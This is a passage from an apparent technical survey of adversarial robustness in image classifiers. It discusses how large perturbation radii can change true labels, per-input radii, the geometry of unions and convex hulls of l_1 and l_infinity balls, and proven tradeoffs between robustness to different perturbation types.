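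We would expect both figures from a network that almost never changes its answer. The judges saw a new digit in 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones, and the network was right on roughly the rest.

The proof is still correct. It shows that the network outputs the test label throughout the ball, and it requires no assumption about what the perturbed images show. The mistake is to treat that label as the right answer everywhere in the ball. For any certified image with ε\*(x) of 0.4 or less, the certificate proves that the network makes an error, because it guarantees the old label on an image that shows another digit.

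A researcher altered those 50 digits on purpose, so the 12% does not estimate the network's accuracy on typical inputs. But robust accuracy is also a worst-case measure. If we scored each perturbed image by its own true label, robust accuracy on those digits would be at most 12%.

### Why such a network does well on test data

A classifier can be accurate on ordinary digits and still ignore changes that turn one digit into another. Jacobsen and colleagues gave a simple example in 2019. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. MNIST pixels are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so rounding barely reduces accuracy, and it removes most changes smaller than 0.5. But an attacker can add grey strokes just below the threshold to a picture of a 1 until people see a 4. Rounding erases the strokes, so the classifier gives both pictures the same label.

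The test set does not reveal this fault because it contains no such pictures. MNIST digits are centered, upright and almost purely black and white, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that even an unlimited supply of them might never include the altered ones. On such uniform data, a network can rely on what they call overly robust features, which predict the dataset's labels and withstand large perturbations but do not determine what people see. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 should be a poor guide to whether an image shows an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well and withstands l_infinity changes of 0.4.

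They make the idea exact with an artificial task in which the true label is the sign of the first entry, x₁, which is 0.5 or −0.5. A second entry, x₂, is 1 or −1. In the world at large, x₂ has the same sign as x₁ barely more often than chance, say 50.5% of the time. Collecting and cleaning the data removes unusual cases, so the signs agree about 95% of the time in the resulting dataset.

A classifier that uses only x₂ then has about 95% robust accuracy on this dataset at an l_infinity radius of 0.99, since no change of that size can reverse the sign of x₂. However, changing x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 reverses its sign and with it the true label. An attacker can do this to every input without changing the classifier's answer. This failure doesn't show up in the test score because the training and test data went through the same cleaning.

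The input also has many other entries, each slightly correlated with the label. The classifier that is most accurate on the cleaned data uses all of them, and an attacker can defeat it by shifting each one slightly, without changing the true label. A classifier that is too sensitive and one that is too invariant can therefore both score well on the same dataset.

High robust accuracy at a large radius is a reason to check whether the perturbations change the true label. At a radius of 0.5 on MNIST, an attacker can make every pixel the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, still measured about 80% accuracy at this radius with the attack they had used in training. Using more, smaller steps cut this to 30%, and another variant of the attack cut it to between 14% and 20%,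 so the network had seemed robust only because the first attack was weak. But their network trained for a radius of 0.4 kept about 90% accuracy under every attack they tried, even though people see a different digit in many images within that ball.

### Training against both kinds of error

If designers know that a feature should not affect the label, they can vary it at random during training, a technique called data augmentation. In the artificial task, randomizing x₂ would force the classifier to use x₁. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST by letting the training attack rotate and shift each digit slightly before adding an l_infinity change. These networks agreed with people on altered digits more often than networks trained without the rotations and shifts. High robust accuracy also became harder to reach as the radius grew, as it should if large changes alter the label. But networks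 trained at large radii still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

Rauter and colleagues instead added invariance examples to the training data. They made 500 with the automated method and asked ten people to label them, because the algorithm's labels proved unreliable. Further training an ordinary network on examples with these unreliable labels reduced its accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.9% to 7.9%.

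With human labels the order of training mattered. The best combined result came from training on both kinds of example at once.

| Training | Unaltered digits | l_infinity attack at 0.3 | Handmade invariance examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80% |
| Adversarial only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Compared with adversarial training alone, the mixture gained 13 percentage points on invariance examples and lost 10 against the ordinary attack. The test used only 100 images of each kind and a single attack, and the scores fluctuated during training. The result shows that a network can learn a better compromise on MNIST when people supply the labels, but this labeling would be expensive to repeat for larger datasets.

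### From digits to photographs

Tramèr and colleagues predicted in 2020 that the same conflict would appear on photographs once networks became robust enough on them. Small objects make the conflict unavoidable for l_2, because a change of modest norm can cover them. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at an l_2 norm of 19, while a random change of the same norm was invisible. For l_infinity, they cite earlier work in which a change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class.

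These examples show that the norm of a change does not reliably indicate whether the true label changes. But the changes are much larger than the usual ImageNet radii, so the examples do not show that those radii are too large.

On CIFAR-10, some researchers trained at 32/255, four times the usual radius. Changes of that size can turn one class into another, and Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people. Shaeiri and colleagues could train a network at 32/255 only by starting from one already trained at 8/255. The resulting network labeled 33% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 87% for standard adversarial training at 8/255. Its robust accuracy at 32/255 was 16%, while guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. So on photographs, unlike on MNIST, an excessive radius clearly reduced accuracy on unperturbed images.

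*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) examines intermediate perturbation sizes. At a radius of 16/255, some attacked CIFAR-10 images look unchanged, while others begin to resemble another class. One frog, for example, looks partly like a deer. Low-contrast images change class at smaller radii than high-contrast ones. Raising the radius of standard adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 81% to 65%.

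Their remedy treats the two kinds of change differently during training. For changes that should preserve the label, the attack must keep the image close to the original by a learned measure of visual similarity. For changes that may alter the label, the network's target is a weighted average of its predictions on the original and on a strongly attacked version. On a large network, this raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 56.2% to 58.0% with no loss on unperturbed images. At 16/255, accuracy under two gradient-free attacks, chosen because they tend to preserve the label, rose from 30.9% to 35.3%. However, the method uses the network's own prediction in place of a human label, so it can be no better than that prediction.

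Addepalli and colleagues assumed that changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 are invisible and never alter the true label. Two years later, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on the network that leads RobustBench with 73.71% robust accuracy. AutoAttack had produced misclassified versions of 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people and the language model GPT-4 labeled these versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, or about 280, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. The others showed no clear object.

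For roughly 3% of the test set, these judges saw a different class inside the usual ball. For those images, ε\*(x) was therefore at most 8/255, far less than the distance between training images of different classes.

When the ball is too large, robust accuracy can be too high for one network and too low for another. The certified MNIST network kept its old answer when the true label changed, and robust accuracy counted this as correct. On the roughly 280 deceptive photographs, the CIFAR-10 network changed its answer as people did, and robust accuracy counted this as a failure. These images are neither sensitivity examples nor invariance examples, because the new prediction matches the new label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines a change as adversarial only if the true label stays the same, which excludes such cases.

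When Bartoldson and colleagues left out the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. They also estimated that people would score about 90% on the full set of attacked images, assuming that people would correctly label the 7,371 that the network got right. They separately forecast that accuracy from adversarial training would also level off near 90% as data and computing power increase. If both estimates hold, a perfect score on this benchmark is out of reach, and part of the gap between the network's score and 100% does not reflect a weakness in the network.

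The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. All three labelers belonged to the research team, and they also mislabeled some of the unperturbed originals, so a few of the invalid images may have been hard to recognize even before they were changed. GPT-4 gave the original label on only 44% of the 2,629 images. The study also doesn't measure how common invariance examples are at 8/255. Finding them requires a search for changes that alter the human label, but AutoAttack searches for changes that alter the network's answer. Nobody looked for invariance examples around the 7,371 images that the network got right.

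### A separate radius for each input

Since ε\*(x) differs between images, a single radius will be too large for some and needlessly small for others. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, replace the fixed ball with a region that depends on the surrounding data:

$$V_x=\{x':\ \rho(x,x')<\rho(x',\text{data of other classes})\}$$

Here ρ is any distance, and the region contains every point that is closer to x than to any data point of another class. Suppose class A has a data point at 0 on a line and class B has points at 1 and 11. With a fixed radius, the balls around 0 and 1 overlap unless the radius is below 0.5, so the ball around 11 must also have a radius below 0.5. Under the new rule, the region around 1 still begins at 0.5, but the region around 11 begins at 5.5, so the classifier must withstand shifts of the point at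 11 by up to 5.5 toward class A.

They prove that a classifier exists whose robust accuracy on the regions V_x equals the best ordinary accuracy any classifier can reach. It gives each input its most probable label wherever data can occur, and gives every other input the label of the nearest point where data can occur. No classifier can reach the same robust accuracy on regions that are strictly larger around every input.

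A majority vote among the k training examples nearest to the input converges to this ideal as data accumulates. For ordinary accuracy, k must grow without limit but more slowly than the number n of training examples. For robustness on these regions, k must also grow faster than the logarithm of n, because the vote has to be right throughout each region, and with too few neighbors it will be wrong somewhere.

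However, the regions come from the data rather than from human judgment. In the stroke example, the image with its stroke erased lies inside V_x, so the ideal classifier gives it the wrong label. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes a related rule: the required ball around each input is the largest on which a reference classifier with the best possible accuracy assigns a single label. In practice that classifier is unknown, so nobody can compute the resulting error directly from a sample.

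*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) adjusts the radius of each image during the training of deep networks. After a few rounds at a fixed radius, the method attacks each image at a slightly larger radius than before. The image's radius grows if the network withstands this attack and shrinks if the network fails even at the old radius.

On CIFAR-10, this raised a large network's accuracy on unperturbed images from 86.9% to 91.3%, and its accuracy under projected gradient descent at 8/255 from 44.8% to 46.5%. On ImageNet, the benefit depended on the size of the attack. The table compares a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) trained this way with one trained at a fixed 16/255. The attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error.

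| Training radius | Unperturbed | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 16/255 | 51.0% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 35.8% |
| Separate for each image | 62.7% | 61.5% | 54.6% | 39.9% | 22.7% |

The loss at 16/255 is harmless only on images whose true label changes at that size. Balaji and colleagues show pictures that suggest some of the loss comes from such images, since those with small radii tend to look ambiguous and to change class under large perturbations. But the method has no access to the true label. A successful attack may have changed the true label, or it may have caused the kind of mistake that training should correct. The method shrinks the radius in both cases, so it trains for the least robustness on the images where the network is weakest.

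The gains were also measured only against projected gradient descent, and similar gains have disappeared under stronger attacks. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that margin training, which also gives each image its own radius, produced models no more robust to AutoAttack than standard adversarial training did.

Even if ε\*(x) were known for every image, a ball with a radius just below it would exclude every larger change that preserves the label, such as the nearly invisible change to the tennis ball photograph. To include that change without the strawberry, the set must extend farther in some directions than in others.

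## The geometry of a union of l_p balls

A union of balls is one way to make a perturbation set reach farther in some directions than in others. An l_1 ball reaches farthest in directions that change a single entry, and an l_infinity ball reaches farthest in directions that change every entry equally. These extreme points explain why, as stated earlier, ε₁ must lie between ε∞ and dε∞ for neither ball to contain the other. Changing one entry by ε₁ gives a point outside the l_infinity ball if ε₁ is larger than ε∞. Changing all d entries by ε∞ gives a perturbation with an l_1 norm of dε∞, which is outside the l_1 ball if dε∞ is larger than ε₁.

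CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 entries, so with an l_infinity radius of 8/255, the l_1 radius must lie between 0.031 and 96.4 for neither ball to contain the other. The usual l_1 radius of 12 is well inside this range. If the l_1 radius were below the range, the l_infinity ball would contain the l_1 ball, and the union would just be the l_infinity ball.

The same reasoning works for any two norms p < q, where Croce and Hein give the condition as

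$$\epsilon_q<\epsilon_p<d^{\frac1p-\frac1q}\,\epsilon_q$$

A union used in a published test can include a ball that lies entirely inside another. *S2O* reports union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an l_infinity radius of 2/255, an l_2 radius of 0.5 and an l_1 radius of 12. Shifting all 3,072 entries by 2/255 gives an l_2 norm of 0.43, so the l_2 ball contains the entire l_infinity ball. The l_infinity attack can therefore lower the measured union accuracy only by finding changes that the l_2 attack missed.

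### The midpoint of two allowed changes

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every l_p ball with p of at least 1 is convex, but a union of two such balls is not convex if neither contains the other. In the four-pixel example, with radii of 0.1 for l_infinity and 0.3 for l_1, the change (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is in the l_infinity ball and (0.3, 0, 0, 0) is in the l_1 ball. Their midpoint, (0.2, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), has an l_infinity norm of 0.2 and an l_1 norm of 0.35, so it is in neither ball.

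The gap is much wider on real images. In a CIFAR-10 photograph with four black pixels (twelve color entries), the l_infinity ball lets an attacker brighten every entry by 8/255, and the l_1 ball lets the attacker turn the four pixels white. The midpoint of these two changes adds 4/255 to all 3,072 entries and a further 0.5 to the twelve entries of those pixels.

| Change | l_infinity | l_1 | l_2 |
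|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 on every entry | 0.031 | 96.4 | 1.74 |
| 1 on twelve entries | 1 | 12 | 3.46 |
| Midpoint of the two | 0.516 | 54.2 | 1.99 |
| Usual radius | 0.031 | 12 | 0.5 |

The midpoint exceeds the l_infinity limit by a factor of 16 and the l_1 limit by a factor of more than four, and it also lies outside the l_2 ball. A person would see only four grey dots on a slightly brighter picture. The union already requires the classifier to withstand four white dots and, separately, twice as much brightening. If neither change alters the true label, the weaker mixture probably doesn't either. A classifier with 100% union accuracy could therefore still get this image wrong, because the union doesn't include it.

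### How much the union leaves out

The convex hull of the union fills these gaps, since it contains every weighted average of allowed changes. It is also exactly the set of changes the affine adversary can make by splitting one budget between the two balls.

To compare the hull with the union, Croce and Hein asked how short a change can be and still lie outside each. For the union, the smallest l_p norm, r, satisfies

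$$r^{p}=\epsilon_\infty^{p}+(d-1)\Big(\frac{\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\infty}{d-1}\Big)^{p}$$

To escape both balls, a change needs one entry of magnitude at least ε∞ and entries whose magnitudes sum to at least ε₁. The smallest such change in l_2 norm puts ε∞ on one entry and spreads the rest of the sum evenly over the other d − 1. Spreading a fixed sum over more entries lowers its l_2 norm, so the l_2 norm needed to escape falls as images get larger.

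With the usual CIFAR-10 radii and p = 2, the largest l_2 ball that fits inside the union has radius r = 0.218, less than half the usual l_2 radius of 0.5. A change just outside this ball looks harmless. If an attacker shifts one color entry by nine steps out of 255 and every other entry by one step, the change has an l_2 norm of 0.220, but it is outside both balls because its l_1 norm is 12.08 and its l_infinity norm is 9/255.

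For the hull, the smallest norm, R, is

$$R=\frac{\epsilon_1}{(k+\alpha^{q})^{1/q}}$$

where k and α are the whole and fractional parts of ε₁/ε∞, and 1/p + 1/q = 1. When the ratio is a whole number and p = 2, this simplifies to the square root of ε₁ε∞. On CIFAR-10 the ratio is 382.5, so k is 382, α is 0.5 and the result is 12 divided by the square root of 382.25, or about 0.614. The largest l_2 ball inside the hull is therefore nearly three times as wide as the one inside the union, and it contains the usual l_2 ball.

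The number of entries, d, does not appear in the hull formula because whether a change is in the hull depends only on its largest entries. If ε₁ is exactly k times ε∞, a change is in the hull when the k largest absolute values of its entries add up to at most ε₁. If the ratio ε₁/ε∞ is not a whole number, the next largest entry counts in part. This test follows from a duality between norms that *Geometry of Sparsity-Inducing Norms* (Chancelier, De Lara and colleagues, 2025) studies for a different purpose, finding solutions with few nonzero entries.

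For a change to lie in the hull on CIFAR-10, its 382 largest entries plus half of the next must add up to at most 12. The midpoint above is on the surface of the hull, because its twelve large entries contribute 6.19 and the next 370.5 contribute 5.81, for a total of exactly 12. The other 2,689 entries make no difference as long as they are no larger than the 383rd, so an attacker cannot leave the hull by spreading a change thinly over a larger image. The smallest change in l_2 norm that leaves the hull shifts about 382 entries by slightly more than 8/255, and its norm is the same however many other entries the image has.

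The next table applies both formulas to the usual radii, taking an ImageNet picture as 224 by 224 pixels in three colors.

| Dataset | l_infinity radius | l_1 radius | Largest l_2 ball in the union | Largest l_2 ball in the hull | Usual l_2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10 | 0.46 | 1.74 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 3 |

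The hull of the l_1 and l_infinity balls contains the usual l_2 ball only on CIFAR-10. Some researchers choose the radii so that the hull contains the l_2 ball. For ImageNet, *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models* (Croce and Hein, 2022) uses an l_1 radius of 255 and an l_2 radius of 2, which is almost exactly the l_2 radius the hull formula gives. In both of *S2O*'s sets of radii, the l_2 ball extends beyond the hull. Its l_2 radii are 0.5 and 1.5, but the largest l_2 balls that fit inside the hulls have radii of 0.307 and 0.614.

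### Why a linear classifier is safe on the whole hull

A linear classifier that is robust on both balls is also robust on their convex hull. Its decision boundary is flat, so if both balls lie on one side of it, every line segment between them does too.

The four-pixel classifier illustrates this if we raise its score by 0.3, to 3x₄ − 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5. The image (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8) then scores 1.0 and gets the label A. The l_infinity change (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1) lowers the score to 0.4, and the l_1 change (0, 0, 0, −0.3) lowers it to 0.1. These are the largest drops possible in each ball, so the classifier is robust on the union. The midpoint of the two changes is outside both balls, but its score is the average of 0.4 and 0.1, which is 0.25, and a weighted average of positive scores cannot be negative.

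At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, a linear classifier that withstands every change in the l_1 and l_infinity balls therefore also withstands every change in the l_2 ball of radius 0.5. This is the reason for training on only the l_1 and l_infinity norms.

### Why a neural network may not be

A network's decision boundary can bend into the gaps between the balls. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network can compute absolute values, sums and maxima exactly, so it can compute both the l_1 and the l_infinity distance from a given photograph. We could build one that gives the correct label unless both distances exceed their limits. It would be robust on the whole union around that photograph and wrong at every point outside, including the midpoint with the four grey dots. Nobody would train such a network on purpose, but the example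 proves that robustness on the union does not guarantee robustness at any point outside it.

Tramèr and Boneh found a similar gap for a whole data distribution. In some settings of their artificial classification task, a nonlinear classifier can be robust on the union of an l_1 and an l_infinity ball, but no classifier can be robust to mixtures of the two.

The linear argument still applies to a ReLU network close to each input, because the network divides the input space into regions with flat borders and is linear within each one. In 2019, Croce and Hein applied the argument to the borders of the input's region and the decision boundaries inside it. If none of these flat surfaces crosses the l_1 ball or the l_infinity ball, none crosses the hull, so the predicted class stays the same throughout the hull. This certificate requires both balls to fit inside one linear region. The CIFAR-10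 radii in that paper were small, at 2 for l_1 and 2/255 for l_infinity.

For larger balls, Croce and Hein conjectured in 2022 that networks would approximately follow the hull. They took a network trained for l_infinity robustness on CIFAR-10 and trained it briefly on l_1 and l_infinity attacks at several pairs of radii, from 16/255 for l_infinity and 6 for l_1 to 4/255 and 24. They chose the pairs so that the hull always contained an l_2 ball of radius about 0.62, while the radius of the largest l_2 ball inside the union varied from about 0.12 to 0.43 by the formula above (0.13 to 0.44 in the paper). If robustness followed the union, the networks should have differed widely under l_2 attacks, but their robustness curves were nearly the same.

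This is good evidence that these networks' decision boundaries do not bend sharply into the gaps in l_2 directions. But some of the similarity may come from their shared starting network, which already had 59.8% robust accuracy at an l_2 radius of 0.5, compared with about 68% after the extra training at the usual radii. The experiment also provides little evidence about the outer parts of the hull, because an l_2 ball of radius 0.62 does not reach the midpoint, whose l_2 norm is 1.99.

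A certificate can cover the hull without any such conjecture. Many certifiers bound a network's output by linear functions and then find the minimum and maximum of those functions over the perturbation set. A linear function has the same minimum and maximum over a set as over its convex hull. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, use this fact for attacks that change a few pixels by any amount, whose perturbation set is also not convex. For the union of an l_1 and an l_infinity ball, a certifier that uses one set of linear bounds for the whole union therefore proves robustness on the hull as well. If it uses different bounds for each ball, the two proofs together cover only the union.

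### Whether l_1 and l_infinity attacks overlap

Two balls can share most of their volume even if neither contains the other, but attacks on them may still find different changes. In 2019, Croce and Hein used projected gradient descent in an l_1 ball and an l_infinity ball to attack normally trained networks for digits, clothing, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. On all four datasets, every change found in one ball lay outside the other. They concluded that robustness is much harder to achieve on the union than on one ball.

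By contrast, a change drawn uniformly at random from the l_1 ball in the CIFAR-10 test has about a 98% chance of also lying inside the l_infinity ball. This figure comes from a volume formula in Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's paper and ignores the limits on pixel values. Such a change spreads over thousands of entries and moves each by a fraction of a step.

Volume is a poor guide to what an attacker can do, because attacks, unlike random changes, move toward the corners, which hold almost none of the volume. An l_1 attack mostly changes the few entries where the loss is steepest, and the change to each soon exceeds 2/255. An l_infinity attack changes nearly every entry by the maximum allowed. If it changes all 3,072 entries by 2/255, the l_1 norm of the change is about 24, twelve times the l_1 radius.

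Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen found the same mismatch when they enclosed the hull for few-pixel attacks in a slightly larger shape similar to an l_1 ball. As the number of pixels grows, the two volumes become almost equal, but the larger shape gives much looser bounds. Suppose an attacker can change two pixels, and the most damaging pixel can lower a score by 5 and the next by 3. The score can fall by 8 over the hull but by 10 over the larger shape, as if the attacker could change the most damaging pixel twice.

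The shared part of the balls can still contain successful attacks, despite the lack of overlap in the attack results. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) capped how far an l_1 attack could change any single entry, which confined the attack to the intersection of an l_1 ball and an l_infinity ball. They tested three attacks on each of six ordinarily trained networks. In all 18 combinations, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's success, with a median of 97%. The largest change to any entry typically fell by 80%.

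For one CIFAR-10 network, the table shows how often an l_1 attack of radius 4 succeeded on images that the network had labeled correctly.

| Largest change allowed to any entry | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No cap | 95.6% |
| 16/255 | 91.8% |
| 8/255 | 86.5% |

Every change in the last row lies inside both of the usual CIFAR-10 balls, whose radii are 12 and 8/255. So for at least 86.5% of these images, their intersection contains a change that makes the network misclassify the image.

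Both findings can hold because Croce and Hein recorded where attacks ended up, while Shirian and colleagues searched for other perturbations that would have worked. Nothing required the uncapped attack to stay in the intersection. When Shirian and colleagues gave it the same l_1 norm as a successful capped attack on the CIFAR-10 network, its largest entry had a median of 0.306, about ten times the usual l_infinity radius, compared with 0.063 for the capped attack.

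The difference in radii does not explain the disagreement either. Shirian and colleagues also tested one CIFAR-100 network with the same l_1 radius of 2 and cap of 2/255 as the 2019 CIFAR-10 test. Their main attack, an adaptive form of projected gradient descent, still kept at least 95% of its success.

The search has to apply the cap from the beginning. At a cap of 16/255, attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time when the changes were found without the cap and then trimmed to fit it, and 92.2% of the time when the search applied the cap throughout. Trimming removes part of the change without letting the attacker make up for it elsewhere. Testing the overlap by trimming l_1 attack results to fit the l_infinity ball would therefore greatly underestimate how often attacks succeed there.

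Even a direct search of a set can miss changes that fool the classifier. On an ImageNet transformer, the main attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every change allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed successful changes for many images.

So an ordinary network probably fails on many images under both balls, and the absence of shared attack results is weak evidence that the balls expose different images. Training against one ball can change this. On two networks trained for l_infinity robustness, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, the main attack kept 95% of its success only with no cap. We would expect this if training had removed the networks' weakness to small changes spread over the image but not their weakness to large changes in a few entries. The evidence is mixed, though, because a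 second l_1 attack on the same networks kept its success under a cap of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

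## Why robustness to one ball can cost robustness to another

Training a network against l_infinity attacks may leave it weak against l_1 attacks because the training included none. Tramèr and Boneh asked in 2019 whether the two kinds of robustness can also conflict, so that a classifier can have either one but not both. They proved that this happens in a simple artificial task, and measured how much robust accuracy neural networks lose when they must withstand several kinds of attack.

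### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) introduced the task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

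The strong feature, x₀, usually equals the label. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted from zero toward the label by a small amount, η. The constant α sets how well the weak features together predict the label.

Suppose p₀ is 0.95, d is 10,000 and α is 3, so η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label 51.2% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 300 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label's 99.9% of the time. A classifier could therefore use either the sign of x₀ or the sign of the sum.

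Suppose an attacker can use either an l_infinity ball of radius 2η, here 0.06, or an l_1 ball of radius 2. The l_infinity attack cannot reverse x₀, but it can move every weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong label, which takes the mean of their sum from 300 to −300. The l_1 attack can move x₀ from 1 to −1. If it targets the weak features instead, it can change their sum by at most 2.

| Classifier | No attack | l_infinity attack | l_1 attack |
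|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The norm determines which feature is robust. Reversing x₀ takes a change of size 2 in every norm, whereas reversing the weak features takes a change of 0.06 in l_infinity and 600 in l_1. In l_2 it takes 2α, which is 6 here, regardless of the number of weak features. Tramèr and Boneh extend their result to any two norms l_p and l_q with p below 2 and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

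### Why no classifier withstands both attacks

Neither classifier in the table is any use against both attacks, and Theorem 1 proves that no other classifier does better than guessing. Let S∞ be the l_infinity ball of radius 2η and S₁ the l_1 ball of radius 2. Then every classifier f satisfies

$$\frac{R(f;S_\infty)+R(f;S_1)}{2}\ \ge\ \frac12$$

where R is robust error. A classifier that always outputs +1 already has an average error of 1/2. Robust error on the union is never lower than this average, so it is at least 1/2 as well.

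The proof compares two attacked inputs. The first has label +1, and the l_infinity attack has changed the mean of its weak features to −η but left its x₀ usually positive. The second has label −1, and the l_1 attack has reversed its x₀, which is now usually positive, but left its weak features with a mean of −η. The two attacked inputs have exactly the same distribution, so whenever a classifier answers +1, it is right about the first and wrong about the second.

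Write a for the probability that f outputs +1 on such inputs. Write b for the probability that it outputs +1 on their mirror images, which have a mostly negative x₀ and weak features with a mean of +η. These come from label −1 after the l_infinity attack and from label +1 after the l_1 attack. The two accuracies are then

$$\text{l}_\infty:\ \tfrac12 a+\tfrac12(1-b)\qquad\qquad \text{l}_1:\ \tfrac12 b+\tfrac12(1-a)$$

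They add up to 1 whatever a and b are, so the average error is exactly 1/2. The proof uses one particular change from each ball, and the worst changes cause at least as much error, which gives the inequality.

Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive if no classifier has a usefully low average error against both. Formally, every classifier's average error must be at least 1 divided by the number of classes. This threshold equals the error of random guessing only when there are two classes. With ten classes, the threshold would be 10%, while guessing gives an error of 90%.

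The conflict between l_infinity and l_1 robustness differs from the one Tsipras and colleagues found in the same task, between ordinary accuracy and l_infinity robustness. They proved that if p₀ is 0.95, any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. That conflict disappears when p₀ is 1, because x₀ alone then gives perfect accuracy and perfect l_infinity robustness. Theorem 1 still holds, since its proof never uses p₀. One classifier would then have 100% robust accuracy against the l_infinity attack and another 99.9% against the l_1 attack, but no single classifier could average more than 50% across the two attacks, even with more training data or a larger network.

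### Hiding the strong feature by moving it

Theorem 2 replaces the l_1 attack with small rotations and translations. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) studied these in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, using an attack that shifts a small image by up to three pixels in each direction and rotates it by up to 30 degrees.

To represent such an attack, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid and let the attacker move x₀ to any of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels horizontally and vertically give 7 × 7 = 49 positions. The weak features all have the same distribution, so rearranging only them does not help the attacker. If x₀ were always exactly 1 or −1, a classifier could find it in any position by looking for those values, so in this version x₀ varies, with a mean of y and a standard deviation of 1/α.

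A classifier can withstand this attack by ignoring all N positions and using the weak features elsewhere, but an l_infinity attack reverses those. If it uses x₀ instead, it resists the l_infinity attack, but the attacker can hide x₀. Theorem 2 states that the average error over the two attacks is at least

$$\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

so for large N no classifier does much better than guessing.

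The attacker in the proof first swaps x₀ with a feature at one of the N positions. A value near 1 is not unusual there, because the weak features have a standard deviation of 1. The attacker then fills the original position of x₀ with a value typical of the other class. With many positions to choose from, some weak feature is likely to have such a value. The result looks almost as if x₀ had changed sign, so the argument for Theorem 1 applies with a small correction, which shrinks as N grows because one unusual value is harder to notice among more ordinary ones.

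Tramèr and Boneh estimated the bound numerically for N = 49, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features. In this setting, one classifier has an error below 10% against the l_infinity attack and another has an error below 10% against the moves, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

Engstrom and colleagues had seen a similar conflict on MNIST. Under the worst shift, an ordinary network had 89.8% accuracy and an l_infinity-trained network had 34.1%. Under rotations alone, the two were nearly equal, at 71.0% and 72.0%. Under shifts and rotations combined, the ordinary network had 26.0% accuracy and the l_infinity-trained network had 1.2%. On CIFAR-10, however, l_infinity training did not lower accuracy in this way. Accuracy under the combined attack was 2.8% without it and 6.0% with it.

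### The cost for trained networks

Tramèr and Boneh measured the conflict on images by training networks against several attacks at once. They used two strategies, both of which run every attack on each training input. The "max" strategy trains only on the attacked version with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all versions and averages their losses. If the l_infinity attack raises the loss on an image to 1.5 and the l_1 attack raises it to 0.5, "max" uses only the first version, and "avg" uses both, for a loss of 1.0. The "max" strategy aims for high union accuracy, and "avg" aims for high average accuracy over the attacks.

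To speed up the l_1 attack, they had each step change all the entries with the steepest slopes together, instead of the usual single entry. During training they varied the share of entries changed at random between 0.5% and 20%, because networks overfitted to any fixed share.

The CIFAR-10 tests used an l_infinity radius of 4/255 and an l_1 radius of 7.84, both smaller than the usual ones.

| Training | Unperturbed | l_infinity | l_1 | Union |
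|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| l_infinity only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| l_1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, "avg" | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, "max" | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

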